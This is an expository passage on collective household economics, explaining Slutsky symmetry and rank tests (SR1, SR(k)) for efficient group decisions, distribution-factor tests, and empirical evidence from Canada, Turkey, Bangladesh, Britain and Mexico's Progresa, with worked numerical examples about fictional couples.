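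Browning and colleagues doubt that the second row of the table describes many real households, because they find it hard to imagine a bargain whose outcome depends only on prices and total spending. The square-root couple belongs in that row when its members' utilities are written on the logarithmic scale, since its weight then depends only on prices, yet it satisfies the Slutsky conditions. The entry "Fail" therefore holds in general but has exceptions. On the square-root scale, the same couple belongs in the bottom row, so a household's row depends on how one writes its members' utilities.

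Some variables are also hard to classify in practice. Suppose the weight depends on the household's total income. Income differs from total spending because households save and borrow, so in a demand equation that already includes spending, income can affect demand only through the weight. Income is then a distribution factor, and the household is unitary in this classification. If the weight depends on total spending instead, the household is not unitary. But richer households both earn and spend more, and Browning and colleagues conclude that the two cases may be virtually impossible to tell apart using a survey taken at one time.

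Wages are even harder to classify, because they are the price of free time and may also influence the bargain. Researchers can distinguish the two effects only if the choice of working hours can be separated from the choice of goods.

The table does not cover weights that depend on the members' own choices. If earning more gives Dina or Emil more say, each has a reason to work longer hours. Both could be better off if they agreed to work less and kept the weights the same, so the outcome is not efficient.

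### Other movements that leave no trace

A fixed welfare function makes a group look like a single maximizer by making v parallel to u. Changes in a weight also go undetected when total purchases do not respond to it, which means u is zero. Suppose Dina first buys the 20 units of food she needs and Emil the 10 units of travel he needs. Each then spends any remaining money 40 per cent on food, 30 per cent on clothing and 30 per cent on travel. If their joint budget is 100 and every price is 1, their needs take 30, and the couple buys 48 units of food, 21 of clothing and 31 of travel however they divide the remaining 70, even if Dina gets all of it or none. The weight can therefore depend on prices, income or the weather without affecting the totals.

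Economists name this condition after W. M. Gorman, though Chiappori and Ekeland trace the result to Giovanni Antonelli in 1886. Each member's spending on each good has to rise in a straight line with that member's budget, with the same slope for everyone. The starting points can differ, as they do for Dina and Emil. The household's spending on each good is then the sum of the starting points plus the common slope times total spending, so it doesn't depend on how the members divide the budget. Chiappori and Ekeland report that surveys of consumer spending provide strong evidence against both parts of the condition. People tend to change the composition of their spending as they get richer, and they change it in different ways.

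Transferable utility has the same effect. Chiappori and Ekeland add a result of Theodore Bergstrom and Richard Cornes that loosens the condition slightly. The value of an extra unit of money must still be equal for both partners, but it may vary with the goods they share. Efficient partners then disagree only about who gets the money. Chiappori and Ekeland find this an odd picture of a family, since parents would always have to agree on which house to choose, which brand of new car to buy and how much schooling each child should get.

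Two partners with identical tastes cannot be told apart from a single person if each partner's utility depends only on the household's total purchases and both have the same utility function. Any weighted average of two copies of a function is the function itself, so the weight μ has no effect on demand. With private goods, total purchases can depend on how the partners divide the budget, even when their tastes are identical. Suppose each partner wants 40 units of food before anything else and spends any remaining money on wine. At unit prices and a budget of 100, an equal split leads them to buy 80 units of food and 20 of wine. If one partner gets 80 and the other 20, they buy 60 of food and 40 of wine.

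Economists often fit survey data with preferences under which the share of the budget spent on each good changes linearly with the logarithm of spending. If both members of a couple have the same preferences of this kind, the couple's budget shares are those of one such person with a "pseudo-income", which is higher when the couple split their money more unequally. By the formula in Chiappori and Ekeland, a couple who split 100 equally spend it in the same proportions as one person who has 50. If they split it 80 to 20, they spend it in the proportions of a person who has about 61.

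People often marry partners who resemble them, and Browning and colleagues note that such couples may behave almost like one consumer over a limited range. If Dina's and Emil's budget shares for food and travel differed by 0.04 instead of 0.4, the rule based on the price of food relative to clothing would produce mismatches of 0.004 instead of 0.04. Few surveys could detect mismatches that small, so a couple that passes the symmetry test may just be two similar people.

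Even when partners have quite different tastes, the observer needs data in which the weight moves. Browning and colleagues describe a weight that rises from 0 to 0.5 as a distribution factor rises from 0 to 0.25, stays at 0.5 until the factor reaches 0.75, and then climbs to 1. If the factor is the wife's share of income, survey data on couples in which each partner earns at least a quarter will show perfect income pooling, and the observer could not tell from them what happens when one partner loses a job. Similarly, if the prices of food and clothing always rise and fall in the same proportion, Dina's weight never changes under the rule that depends on their ratio.

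A weight can even change within the data while v stays at zero. Since v measures responses to compensated price changes, it is zero if the weight depends only on the couple's standard of living, as measured by the utility function that their purchases imply. If Dina's weight rose as the couple prospered, for example, the couple would look like one person whose tastes lean towards food at higher living standards. Surveys in which everyone faces the same prices cannot contradict a single utility function, because one person's purchases may change with total spending in any way when prices are fixed. Browning and colleagues therefore seem to overstate when they call a weight that varies with total spending "decidedly non-unitary" even in such surveys.

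With only two goods, the couple's demand always passes the symmetry test. When the weight changes at given prices and spending, the couple still spends its whole budget, so the entries of u, each multiplied by its price, add up to zero. Doubling all prices and the budget should leave the weight unchanged, so the entries of v, multiplied by prices, also add up to zero. When both prices are 1, u and v each have the form (a, −a), so one must be a multiple of the other. They can point in different directions only when there are at least three goods.

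Jerison (1997) points out in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that the other half of the Slutsky conditions, negative semidefiniteness, still applies to two goods. Suppose a couple buys only food and travel. She would spend 80 per cent of a budget on food, he would spend 20 per cent, and her weight is 0.5 + 0.5 ln(p_food/p_travel). With a budget of 100 and unit prices, they buy 50 units of each good. If the price of food rises to 1.10 and their budget rises by 5, they can still afford that basket. But her weight rises so much that they now buy 50.5 units of food, slightly more than before, even though food has become more expensive. The diagonal entry for food is therefore positive, so the Slutsky matrix is not negative semidefinite, and no single consumer with fixed tastes would make both choices. A change in the weights can thus show in demand even when the matrix is symmetric.

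### A single consumer without a welfare function

A group that maximizes a fixed welfare function, meaning a fixed function of its members' utilities, looks like a single consumer. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a group can also look like one consumer without maximizing any such function.

His 1997 paper gives an example with two goods and two people who always split their money equally. When both prices are 1 and each person has 2 to spend, one buys a unit of each good and the other buys 1.25 units of the first good and 0.75 of the second. If each receives a little more money, the person who buys more of the first good spends 37.5 per cent of the extra on it, while the other spends 50 per cent. Their combined purchases satisfy the Slutsky conditions in the range of prices and incomes that Jerison considers, so a single consumer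 could have made them. But an equal split can be the best one under a fixed welfare function at all prices only if people who buy relatively more of a good also tend to spend more of any extra money on it, and here they spend less. No such welfare function justifies the split, so no way of writing the two people's utilities gives them constant weights.

*Optimal income distribution rules and representative consumers* states the requirement for groups whose members receive fixed shares of total income. The members' purchases must become more spread out as total income grows. Jerison cites surveys from France, Britain and the United States that are consistent with this pattern, but they describe whole populations and do not show how any particular couple divides its money.

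If no welfare function underlies the single consumer, that consumer's preferences can conflict with those of every member. Jerison constructs an example of two people with equal incomes who would each need 75 per cent more money to offset a doubling of one price. The utility function derived from their joint purchases implies that 12 per cent would be enough. An official who trusted that function could approve the price rise with 20 per cent compensation, which would leave both people worse off. The example depends on both people buying less of one of the goods as they grow richer, which is unusual. If the implied consumer spends a fixed share of its budget on each of two goods, Jerison's bounds limit the error for a doubled price to about 6 per cent.

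Jerison shows that with three or more goods, small changes in the members' tastes typically destroy the symmetry if the rule for dividing income stays the same. A couple with moving weights who divide their money by habit, say by splitting it in half, would therefore pass for one person only by an unlikely coincidence. This does not apply to a couple who maximize a fixed welfare function. When their tastes change, they also change the division, and their purchases still fit a single utility function.

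## Testing price responses for a second decision maker

If a couple's Slutsky matrix is not symmetric, no single fixed utility function can account for its purchases. The couple may be choosing efficiently, but it may also be wasting money or buying erratically. Efficiency limits the form the asymmetry can take. An efficient couple's matrix S is the sum of Σ, which is symmetric and negative semidefinite, and uv′, where u lists how purchases respond to the weight and v lists how the weight responds to compensated price changes. Every column of uv′ is a multiple of u, so its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most one. Economists call this condition on S "symmetric plus rank one", or SR1. An observer can check it without knowing the weight, the members' preferences or who consumed what.

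### From a demand system to a rank

Slutsky entries are derivatives, so the observer first has to estimate demand functions from a list of purchases. A common choice is the quadratic almost ideal demand system, or QUAIDS. It predicts each good's budget share from the logarithm of every price, the logarithm of real spending and the square of that last logarithm.

Researchers often make the price coefficients symmetric when they fit such a system, but for this test they have to leave them free. Suppose every price and total spending are 1 at the reference point, and the logarithm of real spending is 0. The mismatch between food and clothing at that point is the coefficient on the price of clothing in the food equation minus the coefficient on the price of food in the clothing equation.

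The observer can't test SR1 on S directly, because the data do not show which part of S is Σ and which is uv′. Subtracting S′, which is S with its rows and columns exchanged, removes the unknown symmetric part:

M = S − S′ = uv′ − vu′

Every column of M is a combination of u and v, so an efficient couple's M has a rank of at most two. M is also antisymmetric, meaning that M_ki is always −M_ik, and this makes its rank an even number. To see why, number the goods so that M_12 is not zero. If M has rank two, its first two rows determine all the other entries:

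M_ik = (M_1i M_2k − M_1k M_2i)/M_12

Subtracting these predicted values from the actual ones turns the first two rows and columns to zero and leaves a smaller antisymmetric matrix. If this smaller matrix contains only zeros, the rank of M is two. If it has a nonzero entry, the entry across the diagonal is the negative of that one, and repeating the step removes two more rows and columns. The rank therefore increases in steps of two.

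The observer first tests whether M could be zero, as it would be for unitary demand. If the data reject that, the observer tests whether M could have rank two, as it would for an efficient couple whose weight changes. If the estimated demand functions are right, a couple that fails both tests is not efficient.

### Fay and Gus buy five goods

Fay and Gus spend their money on food, clothing, travel, wine and books, all of them private. Both have logarithmic utility. Fay's budget shares, in that order, are (0.4, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15), and Gus's are (0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.2, 0.35). All prices and total spending are 1, so u is the difference between their shares:

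u = (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2)

Fay's weight is one half at these prices. It rises by 0.2 per unit increase in the logarithm of the price of food, and falls by 0.1 for the same increase in the price of clothing or books. This gives

v = (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, −0.1)

The mismatch between food and clothing is M_12 = u_1 v_2 − u_2 v_1 = 0.3 × (−0.1) − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.05. The same calculation for every pair of goods gives the whole of M:

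| | Food | Clothing | Travel | Wine | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Clothing | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Travel | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wine | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Books | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

An observer who has only this table can see at once that M is not zero, so the couple's demand is not unitary. To test for rank two, the observer predicts the entries for travel, wine and books from the rows for food and clothing. For travel and books the formula gives

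(0.02 × −0.03 − 0.01 × −0.01)/(−0.05) = 0.01

which matches the table. The predictions for the other two pairs, 0 for travel and wine and 0.01 for wine and books, are also correct.

Suppose the observer had found a mismatch of 0.01 between travel and wine instead of 0, with the mirror entry at −0.01. Each row must still add up to zero at unit prices, so the mismatch between travel and books becomes 0 and the one between wine and books becomes 0.02. The rows for food and clothing are unchanged and still imply a mismatch of 0 between travel and wine, so the check fails. M now has rank four, so no efficient couple could have produced it, whatever the members' tastes and however their weight responds to prices.

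With real data, the check never holds exactly because each entry has sampling error, so the statistical test is whether the departures are larger than that error would explain. The check involves dividing by M_12, which makes the ratio less reliable as a household gets closer to being unitary and M_12 approaches zero. For example, if the estimate of M_12 were −0.02 instead of −0.05, the predicted mismatch for travel and books would be 0.025 instead of 0.01.

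### How many goods the test needs

As the table illustrates, if a buyer spends the whole budget and buys the same quantities when all prices and the budget change in proportion, each row of M adds up to zero once each entry is multiplied by the price of its column. M therefore never has full rank. Its rank is also always even, so with three or four goods it is at most two. Testing SR1 therefore takes at least five goods, whereas three are enough to test symmetry.

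This rules out the most convenient data. Studies of working hours usually treat a couple as buying three goods: his free time, her free time and everything else. Wages differ widely between people, so such data contain a lot of price variation and can be used to reject unitary demand, but never SR1.

SR1 also restricts the signs of price responses, and three goods are enough to test this restriction. An efficient couple may respond to compensated price changes in the wrong direction, as in Jerison's example of a couple who bought more food when its price rose. But a matrix of rank one can reverse the normal response along only one independent direction of price change. With three goods there are two such directions, excluding proportional changes, so at least one response must have the normal sign. Browning and colleagues suspect that this test has little power, meaning that it would often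 fail to detect a household that violates the restriction.

The symmetry test is stricter when there are more goods. For N goods, unitary demand requires (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 separate equations to hold, while SR1 requires (N − 3)(N − 4)/2. With five goods, unitary demand requires six equations and SR1 requires one, so a household passes the SR1 test if that one equation holds. With eight goods, unitary demand requires 21 and SR1 requires 10.

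### Larger groups

In a group of k + 1 people, k weights can move independently, because the weights sum to one. Each of these k weights adds a column times a row to the Slutsky matrix, so the Slutsky matrix differs from Σ by a matrix of rank at most k. This is the condition SR(k). M can then have rank up to 2k, and testing the condition takes at least 2k + 3 goods, or seven goods for three members and nine for four.

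The altered table for Fay and Gus has rank four, so it satisfies the rank condition for a group of three. Suppose a third person, Hal, lives with them. Raising Hal's weight by one moves 0.1 of spending from books to travel, and when the logarithm of the price of wine relative to books rises by one, his weight rises by 0.1. Adding his contribution to the original table changes the three entries for travel, wine and books exactly as described.

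If every failure can be explained by adding another member, the theory eventually becomes impossible to reject. In a group with N members and N goods, let Σ be any matrix with the symmetry, signs and price constraint of a single consumer's matrix. Subtracting Σ from the observed matrix S leaves a remainder that gives zero when multiplied by the prices, so its rank is at most N − 1. The theory allows a remainder of that rank for N members, so every demand function passes.

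The rank condition stops excluding anything at an even smaller group size. With eight goods, M can't have a rank above six, and four members can already produce a rank of six. For a group of that size, only the restriction on the signs of price responses can still exclude anything.

Gérard Debreu, Rolf Mantel and Hugo Sonnenschein had already shown that the total demand of a large enough economy may have almost no structure beyond continuity and the budget constraint. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, place their work between that result and the theory of one consumer. They study groups with few members compared with the number of goods, such as families, committees, or managers bargaining with a union.

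Their main result is a converse. If a smooth demand function satisfies SR(k) around some point, then some group of k + 1 people with well-behaved preferences could produce that demand in a small neighbourhood of the point by deciding efficiently. Hurwicz and Uzawa's theorem gives the corresponding result for one consumer. An observer who knows only the total demand near one set of prices therefore can't find a sharper test of efficiency than SR(k), because any household that passes could be an efficient group.

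Assuming that all goods are private, or that all are public, would not help either. Chiappori and Ekeland show that the same condition is necessary and locally sufficient in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from total purchases which goods the members share.

The word "locally" matters because the hypothetical members whose preferences explain purchases at today's prices may differ from those who explain them at much higher prices. Chiappori and Ekeland strongly suspect that a demand function could satisfy the condition everywhere even if no single group fits it everywhere. A test comparing distant budgets might then reject a household that passed at each budget separately.

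The rank gives only the smallest number of efficient decision makers who could account for the price responses. A family of five with fixed weights has an M of zero, and a demand function that satisfies SR1 also satisfies SR(2). They sum up the link between rank and group size in the phrase "how you consume is how many you are", which is too strong if read literally.

### Canadian singles and couples

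Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied the test to seven years of the Canadian Family Expenditure Survey. The survey suited the test because prices in Canada differed between regions as well as between years. They fitted a quadratic almost ideal demand system (QUAIDS) and tested single women, single men and couples without children separately.

People who live alone should pass the symmetry test, and both single women and single men did. For couples, the data strongly rejected symmetry, and therefore a single utility function, but did not reject SR1.

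Browning and Chiappori also tested a restriction that links prices to distribution factors. These factors affect purchases only through the weight, so purchases must respond to them in the direction u. If an inheritance raised Fay's weight without changing her and Gus's total spending, their five purchases would have to change in the proportions 3, 1, −1, −1 and −2. The columns of M are combinations of u and v, and in this example u is twice the food column minus six times the clothing column. An observer can therefore test whether the response to a distribution factor is a combination of the columns of M without knowing u. The Canadian couples passed this test too.

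The result for couples is more persuasive because singles pass the symmetry test. Symmetry can fail because of a poor functional form or a bad grouping of goods, but those mistakes should affect singles too. Still, the comparison does not rule out a mistake that affects only couples. They could fail the test because QUAIDS fits the shape of their demand curves badly.

Marriage may also change people's tastes. Hubner (2026) tested whether people in couples have the same preferences as singles, using household panels from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain, and rejected the hypothesis in all three. That is a problem for economists who use singles' preferences to work out who gets what in a marriage. It matters much less for the Canadian comparison, which estimates demand separately for each sample and so allows couples' tastes to differ from singles' in any way the demand system can represent.

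Even a strong rejection of symmetry doesn't establish which model is better. The Schwarz criterion, another standard way of choosing between models, applies a penalty for each extra parameter that grows with the sample size. It can therefore favour the unitary model even when an ordinary significance test rejects it.

Suppose a study of 2,400 couples and eight goods finds a departure from symmetry so large that chance alone would produce it only once in 2,000 samples. Symmetry imposes 21 equations. If the usual large-sample distribution applies, the test statistic is about 49, well above the 5 per cent critical value of 33. The Schwarz criterion would favour dropping all 21 equations only if the statistic exceeded 21 times the logarithm of 2,400, or about 163. SR1 imposes only 11 fewer equations than symmetry, but the criterion would still favour it only if it improved the statistic by about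 86, which is more than the 49 gained by dropping all 21. Such a study would provide good evidence that symmetry is not exactly true, but weaker evidence that adding a second decision maker is worth the extra parameters.

### How the test can mislead

Households choose their total spending, which can bias estimates of how demand responds to it. A person who develops a taste for wine may buy more wine and also spend more overall. A researcher who treats total spending as given will then attribute some of the extra wine to the larger budget and overestimate how much wine purchases rise with total spending.

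Carol lives alone and has 120 to spend at unit prices. Suppose the researcher overestimates by 0.1 the share of each extra unit of money that she spends on wine, underestimates the heating share by the same amount, and gets the relevant responses to the prices of food and wine right. The Slutsky entry for the response of wine to the price of food includes the wine share multiplied by the 30 units of food she buys, so it comes out 3 too high, at 10.5. The entry for the response of food to the price of wine is still 7.5, so Carol appears to violate symmetry.

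The error from treating spending as given also has the same form as the effect of a second person. In a linear demand equation, let the estimated spending response of good i be off by e_i. If spending is the only variable that moves with the unexplained changes in taste, the response to the price of good j is off by −e_i c_j, where c_j measures how spending moves with that price in the data. The Slutsky entry is then off by e_i(q_j − c_j), so the error in the Slutsky matrix is a column times a row, like uv′. A single consumer could therefore fail the symmetry test and pass SR1 only because the researcher treated spending as given. QUAIDS also includes the square of spending, which can add another error of this kind and make an efficient couple fail SR1.

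The usual remedy is to use only the differences in spending that are associated with something unrelated to tastes for particular goods. Researchers often choose income, which works only if it is unrelated to those tastes. The Canadian singles offer some reassurance, since they also choose how much to spend and still passed the symmetry test.

An observer who assumes the wrong functional form can err in either direction. Browning and colleagues analyze a couple whose members each need fixed amounts of some goods and divide the rest of their money in fixed proportions. If the weight is constant, the couple's spending on each good is a linear function of total spending. If the weight changes with total spending, the square of spending appears in the demand functions, and the couple generally fails symmetry but satisfies SR1. Within this family of preferences, a curved response to spending is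 a sign that the weight changes with spending. Yet many single people also have curved responses, and QUAIDS includes the square of spending partly to allow for them. A researcher who assumed the simpler preferences could mistake one person's curved response for a second person's influence.

Unobserved differences between households could also cause asymmetry, because the researcher estimates one demand system from many couples with different tastes. Browning and colleagues report that the symmetry results held up when Luo re-examined them in 2002 with a demand system that allowed for such differences, on the assumption that they were unrelated to the variables in the equations.

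Failing to reject SR1 can be weak evidence that it holds. If prices hardly vary, or always move together, the estimated responses are so imprecise that almost any household passes the test. The Canadian data were precise enough to reject symmetry for couples. But a violation of SR1 could be harder to detect than a violation of symmetry, because the part of M that would reveal it could be much smaller.

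Even a true rank of one doesn't prove that a couple cooperates. Browning and colleagues describe a model by Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston in which each partner separately decides how much to contribute to the household's public goods, taking the other's contribution as given. The outcome is usually inefficient. The Slutsky matrix is again a symmetric matrix plus a departure, whose rank can range from one to the number of public goods. Such a couple could therefore satisfy the rank condition if they have one public good and may fail it if they have several, so the test can detect this form of inefficiency only in some households.

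### Tests in other countries

Few researchers have repeated the test, because it requires detailed purchase records and large changes in relative prices. Kapan found both in Turkey. Penglase and Sözbir (2025) report in *Are Households Pareto Efficient?* that his 2009 study used twelve monthly rounds of a spending survey from a single year, when a financial crisis caused high inflation. The results matched the Canadian ones: singles passed the symmetry test, while couples failed it but passed SR1. Browning and colleagues add that Kapan found an exception among traditional rural households, whose purchases were consistent with a single decision maker. If the theory of moving weights is right, either one person decides in those households or the weights do not respond to prices.

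Dauphin and colleagues used twelve years of the British Family Expenditure Survey and also looked at larger families. For couples living with a working child, their results favoured three decision makers. Kapan likewise found that children over 16 took part in decisions. These findings rely on testing SR(2), which requires at least seven goods and precise estimates of many price responses.

Penglase and Sözbir found a way to run the test on working hours, which usually provide only three goods. In rural Bangladesh, 43.4 per cent of men and 30.9 per cent of women had more than one job, often combining farm work with raising livestock or poultry. If both partners have two jobs at different rates of pay, the couple has four kinds of free time, one for each job, and a fifth good that stands for all consumption. The price of each kind of free time is the hourly earnings in that job. Because these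 earnings vary from person to person, the researchers did not need decades of data on shop prices.

The data came from three rounds of the Bangladesh Integrated Household Survey between 2011 and 2019. The sample consisted of couples who lived without other adults and whose children, if any, were no older than 11. The tests rejected symmetry but not SR1. The results stayed the same when the researchers corrected for ways in which people who take several jobs may differ from others, left out couples with children, and allowed hourly earnings to depend on the couple's own choices.

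That last correction matters because many of these jobs are small businesses. Someone who raises chickens may earn less from the fourth hour of work than from the first, in which case the average return is the wrong price for an hour of free time. Penglase and Sözbir use the average as the price and leave out earlier investments in animals and land.

Because they have only five goods, their test of SR1 uses a single equation, whereas eight goods give ten. More precise price responses partly make up for this, but there are still fewer equations for an inefficient couple to violate. The rejection of symmetry, which involves six equations, is the more informative of their two results.

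## Testing with circumstances that shift power but not tastes

The price tests need large changes in relative prices, but many surveys cover a single short period, when all households face similar prices. Such a survey can still reveal a second decision maker if couples differ in their distribution factors. These are circumstances, such as divorce law or whose name is on a benefit payment, that affect the balance of power within a couple but not what the partners like or can afford.

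Suppose a new divorce law raises Dina's weight from 0.5 to 0.6. Dina and Emil's budget shares for food, clothing and travel then move from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.44, 0.30, 0.26), although prices, total spending and both partners' tastes have not changed. An observer who recorded only clothing would conclude that the law made no difference.

### Choosing a factor

If couples where the wife earns more also buy more food, she may have more say, or such couples may like food more. Their purchases fit both explanations. Attanasio and Lechene (2013), in *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, point out that without a theory of marriage and power, researchers cannot test whether a characteristic is a distribution factor or an influence on taste. They have to defend how they classify it by explaining where the differences between couples come from.

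Partners' shares of income are easy to observe, but it is hard to argue that they shift only power, because earnings depend on hours of work, and work changes what people need. If Dina takes a full-time job, the couple may buy more ready meals and train tickets because she has less time to cook and a longer commute, even if her weight in the couple's decisions stays the same. Rents, dividends and other unearned income avoid this problem, but they often come from past work and saving, which also depend on tastes. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) explain in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* that this concern led researchers to look for factors over which couples have less control.

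The wealth each partner brought to the marriage may shift power without changing tastes. Duncan Thomas and colleagues found that in Indonesia the division of this wealth between husband and wife affected children's health, but only in areas where the partners kept control of what they had contributed. The result held when the researchers accounted for current wealth and income. This pattern suggests that power explains the effect, since wealth a woman no longer controls should give her no extra say. Still, a woman who brings a lot of wealth may also have had more schooling, which can change what she wants for her children.

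The sex ratio and divorce law depend less on a couple's own choices. A wife has better prospects if she leaves where men outnumber women or where divorce settlements are generous to her. Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix used both factors in a 2002 study of working hours. Where conditions favoured women, wives worked less and husbands worked more, as one would expect if more power brings more free time. But places with many men may also have unusual jobs, and a state's divorce law may reflect local attitudes to marriage.

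Studying a change in the law within one place avoids these lasting differences between places. Chiappori and Mazzocco cite a House of Lords decision in 2000 that moved England from separate ownership of assets to equal division on divorce. Couples who had married earlier did not choose each other with the new rule in mind. Comparing their purchases before and after the decision is therefore more convincing than comparing regions, if nothing else changed at the same time.

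The recipient of a benefit is the most promising candidate, because governments choose the recipient, sometimes by lottery. A lottery ensures that, on average, the households in each group start with the same tastes. The benefit can still change their tastes afterwards, for instance if the money comes with lessons on nutrition.

### Two factors and one weight

A single factor that changes purchases is enough to reject income pooling. Testing whether the couple is efficient takes at least two. Let z_1 and z_2 be distribution factors and x total spending, with prices fixed. An efficient couple's purchases of good i are then

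q_i = f_i(x, μ(x, z_1, z_2))

Neither factor appears in f_i except through μ. The effect of z_1 on good i is ∂f_i/∂μ × ∂μ/∂z_1, and the effect of z_2 is ∂f_i/∂μ × ∂μ/∂z_2. Dividing one by the other gives

(∂q_i/∂z_1)/(∂q_i/∂z_2) = (∂μ/∂z_1)/(∂μ/∂z_2)

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so if a unit of z_1 has twice the effect of a unit of z_2 on food, it must also have twice the effect on books. Economists call this the proportionality restriction.

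Bourguignon and colleagues illustrate it with a household that has three sources of income: hers, his and a third that belongs to neither. If total spending equals total income, a shift between the sources leaves the budget unchanged, so her income and his can serve as two distribution factors. Suppose Fay and Gus have a total income of 100. Each extra unit that Fay receives raises her weight by 0.002, and each extra unit that Gus receives lowers it by 0.001. At equal weights and unit prices, they spend an extra unit of income like this:

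| Source of the extra unit | Food | Clothing | Travel | Wine | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither partner | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Fay | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Gus | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The three rows would be identical for a single consumer with fixed tastes, but they differ for Fay and Gus. Compared with the top row, Fay's extra unit adds 0.06 to food and 0.02 to clothing, while Gus's subtracts 0.03 and 0.01. Fay's effect is −2 times Gus's for every good. If Gus's unit had instead left clothing at 0.20 and wine at 0.15, the effects would not have been proportional, because his income would have affected some of the goods that respond to the weight and not others.

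Browning and colleagues interpret the ratio as a "power compensation". If Fay receives one more unit and Gus two more, her weight does not change. The couple then buys 0.75 more food, as if the three units had come from the third source. An observer can therefore learn from total purchases how much of one factor offsets another, without learning the weight itself.

If each partner's income strengthens that partner's position, bargaining models make the sharper prediction that the two incomes shift purchases in opposite directions, as they do in the table. In some models, only the ratio of the incomes matters. At a given level of total spending, a one per cent rise in Fay's income and a one per cent rise in Gus's must then have equal and opposite effects. The numbers in the table would satisfy this if Gus earned twice as much as Fay. Bourguignon and colleagues report that a 1994 study by Browning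 and others, using Canadian data, did not reject these restrictions.

With only one factor and no variation in prices, efficiency imposes no restriction, because the observer can treat the factor as the measure of power and every response to it as a response to the weight. Bourguignon and colleagues prove that this always works in the neighbourhood of a given budget. They construct two partners who share all their goods and whose efficient choices reproduce the observed purchases, whatever those are. The same construction shows that proportionality is sufficient as well as necessary. If purchases of every good respond to at least one of the factors and the ratios agree across goods, some efficient couple could have made those purchases. A sharper test would need further assumptions. The result holds whether the goods are private or public and however the partners care about each other.

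Further assumptions can make one factor informative. Suppose purchases follow a form that economists often fit to surveys:

q_i = a_i + b_i x + c_i x ln x + d_i ln z_1 + e_i ln z_2

Efficiency requires d_i/e_i to be the same for every good. Bourguignon and colleagues show that c_i/d_i must also be the same for every good if all goods are private and each partner cares about the other's consumption only through the other's well-being. A researcher with only one factor could test this second condition. A failure would not prove inefficiency, though, because an efficient couple might share some of the goods.

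The number of factors needed to test efficiency also depends on the number of decision makers. With three decision makers, two weights can vary independently, so two factors need not have proportional effects, and the test requires at least three factors.

### Holding one purchase constant

Comparing ratios is awkward in practice because an estimate close to zero in the denominator makes a ratio very imprecise. Bourguignon and colleagues propose an equivalent test that uses purchases of one good to gauge the weight, which avoids division.

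With 100 to spend at unit prices, Fay and Gus buy 10 + 30μ units of food and 15 + 10μ of clothing, where μ is Fay's weight. If they buy 28 units of food, an observer can infer that μ is 0.6 and predict that they buy 21 units of clothing. In general, clothing equals 15 + (food − 10)/3. The prediction is the same whether Fay's weight rose because she received more income or because Gus received less. Among couples with the same total spending and the same food purchases, Gus's income should therefore not help predict clothing purchases. If it does, his income affects clothing by some route other than a single weight.

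In the general case, the observer inverts the demand for food to express one factor, z_1, in terms of total spending, food and z_2, then substitutes the result into the demand for clothing. This gives clothing as a function of total spending, food and z_2, which Bourguignon and colleagues call a z-conditional demand. Efficiency requires that z_2 have no effect in this function. They expect this test to be more powerful than a comparison of ratios, because it only involves checking whether one variable belongs in one equation.

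The method has two weaknesses. First, a couple's taste for food may affect both how much food they buy and how much they have left for clothing. The usual remedy is to use only the differences in food purchases associated with z_1, which works badly if z_1 hardly changes how much food people buy. Second, z_1 has to vary continuously. A lottery that either gives a couple a benefit or doesn't can produce only two levels of food purchases at a given budget, so the observer can't solve for z_1. Attanasio and Lechene criticize a 2009 study by Gustavo Bobonis on this ground, and also for using rainfall as a distribution factor without explaining how it would affect power within Mexican households.

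Where prices vary too, the two kinds of test check each other. As in the Canadian study, the responses to a distribution factor must be a combination of the columns of M, the matrix of price mismatches. For Fay and Gus, the mismatches between food, clothing and travel imply that any distribution factor must satisfy

change in travel = −0.2 × change in food − 0.4 × change in clothing

This prediction comes entirely from price responses, and a researcher can compare it with what couples do after an inheritance.

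Such a comparison also needs fewer goods than the rank test. If the survey combined wine and books into one group, leaving four goods, the rank test could not fail, but the equation for travel still could. With three goods, the equation can't fail either, because the budget alone determines the last change. The comparison requires M to be nonzero. If the weight responds to who receives the income but not to prices, M is zero and the comparison gives no prediction, even if the couple is efficient.

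### A British allowance for mothers

In the late 1970s, Britain transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Using data from the Family Expenditure Survey, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's as the allowance moved. In *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, Almås, Somville and Vandewalle (2020) count this study among the early natural experiments on who receives a household's money.

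Clothing suits this kind of test because the observer usually knows who wears it. A new coat for the wife shows whose wishes prevailed in a way that food for the family does not. But something else could have changed in the same years, such as fashion or the number of women with jobs. Later research on individual households looked at a wider range of goods and again found that mothers and children gained at the expense of fathers. It found no similar shift among married couples without children, who did not receive the allowance, so a general trend in fashion is an unlikely explanation.

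Parents might also feel that money called a child allowance belongs to the children. This could explain more spending on children's clothing, but it hardly explains more spending on women's clothing. The British data are therefore good evidence against income pooling. Because they involve only one factor, they cannot show whether the couples were efficient. They also don't rule out a household utility function that changes with who receives the money, which Browning and colleagues would still call unitary.

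### Progresa and the food budget

Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, paid cash to mothers in poor rural families on condition that their children attended school and visited health centres. The average grant was about 20 per cent of household income. For the evaluation, the government chose 506 localities and randomly selected 320 to start in June 1998. Families in the other 186 received nothing until November 1999.

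Poor families usually spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer. Attanasio and Lechene try to explain why this did not happen in the localities that started early. By May 1999, consumption there was 16 per cent higher than in the localities that waited, but spending on food was also 16 per cent higher. Food made up 79.5 per cent of consumption in the early localities and 80.0 per cent in the others, a difference smaller than its standard error. Attanasio and Lechene had ruled out higher prices and better-quality food as explanations in earlier work, and they attribute the result to the money going to women.

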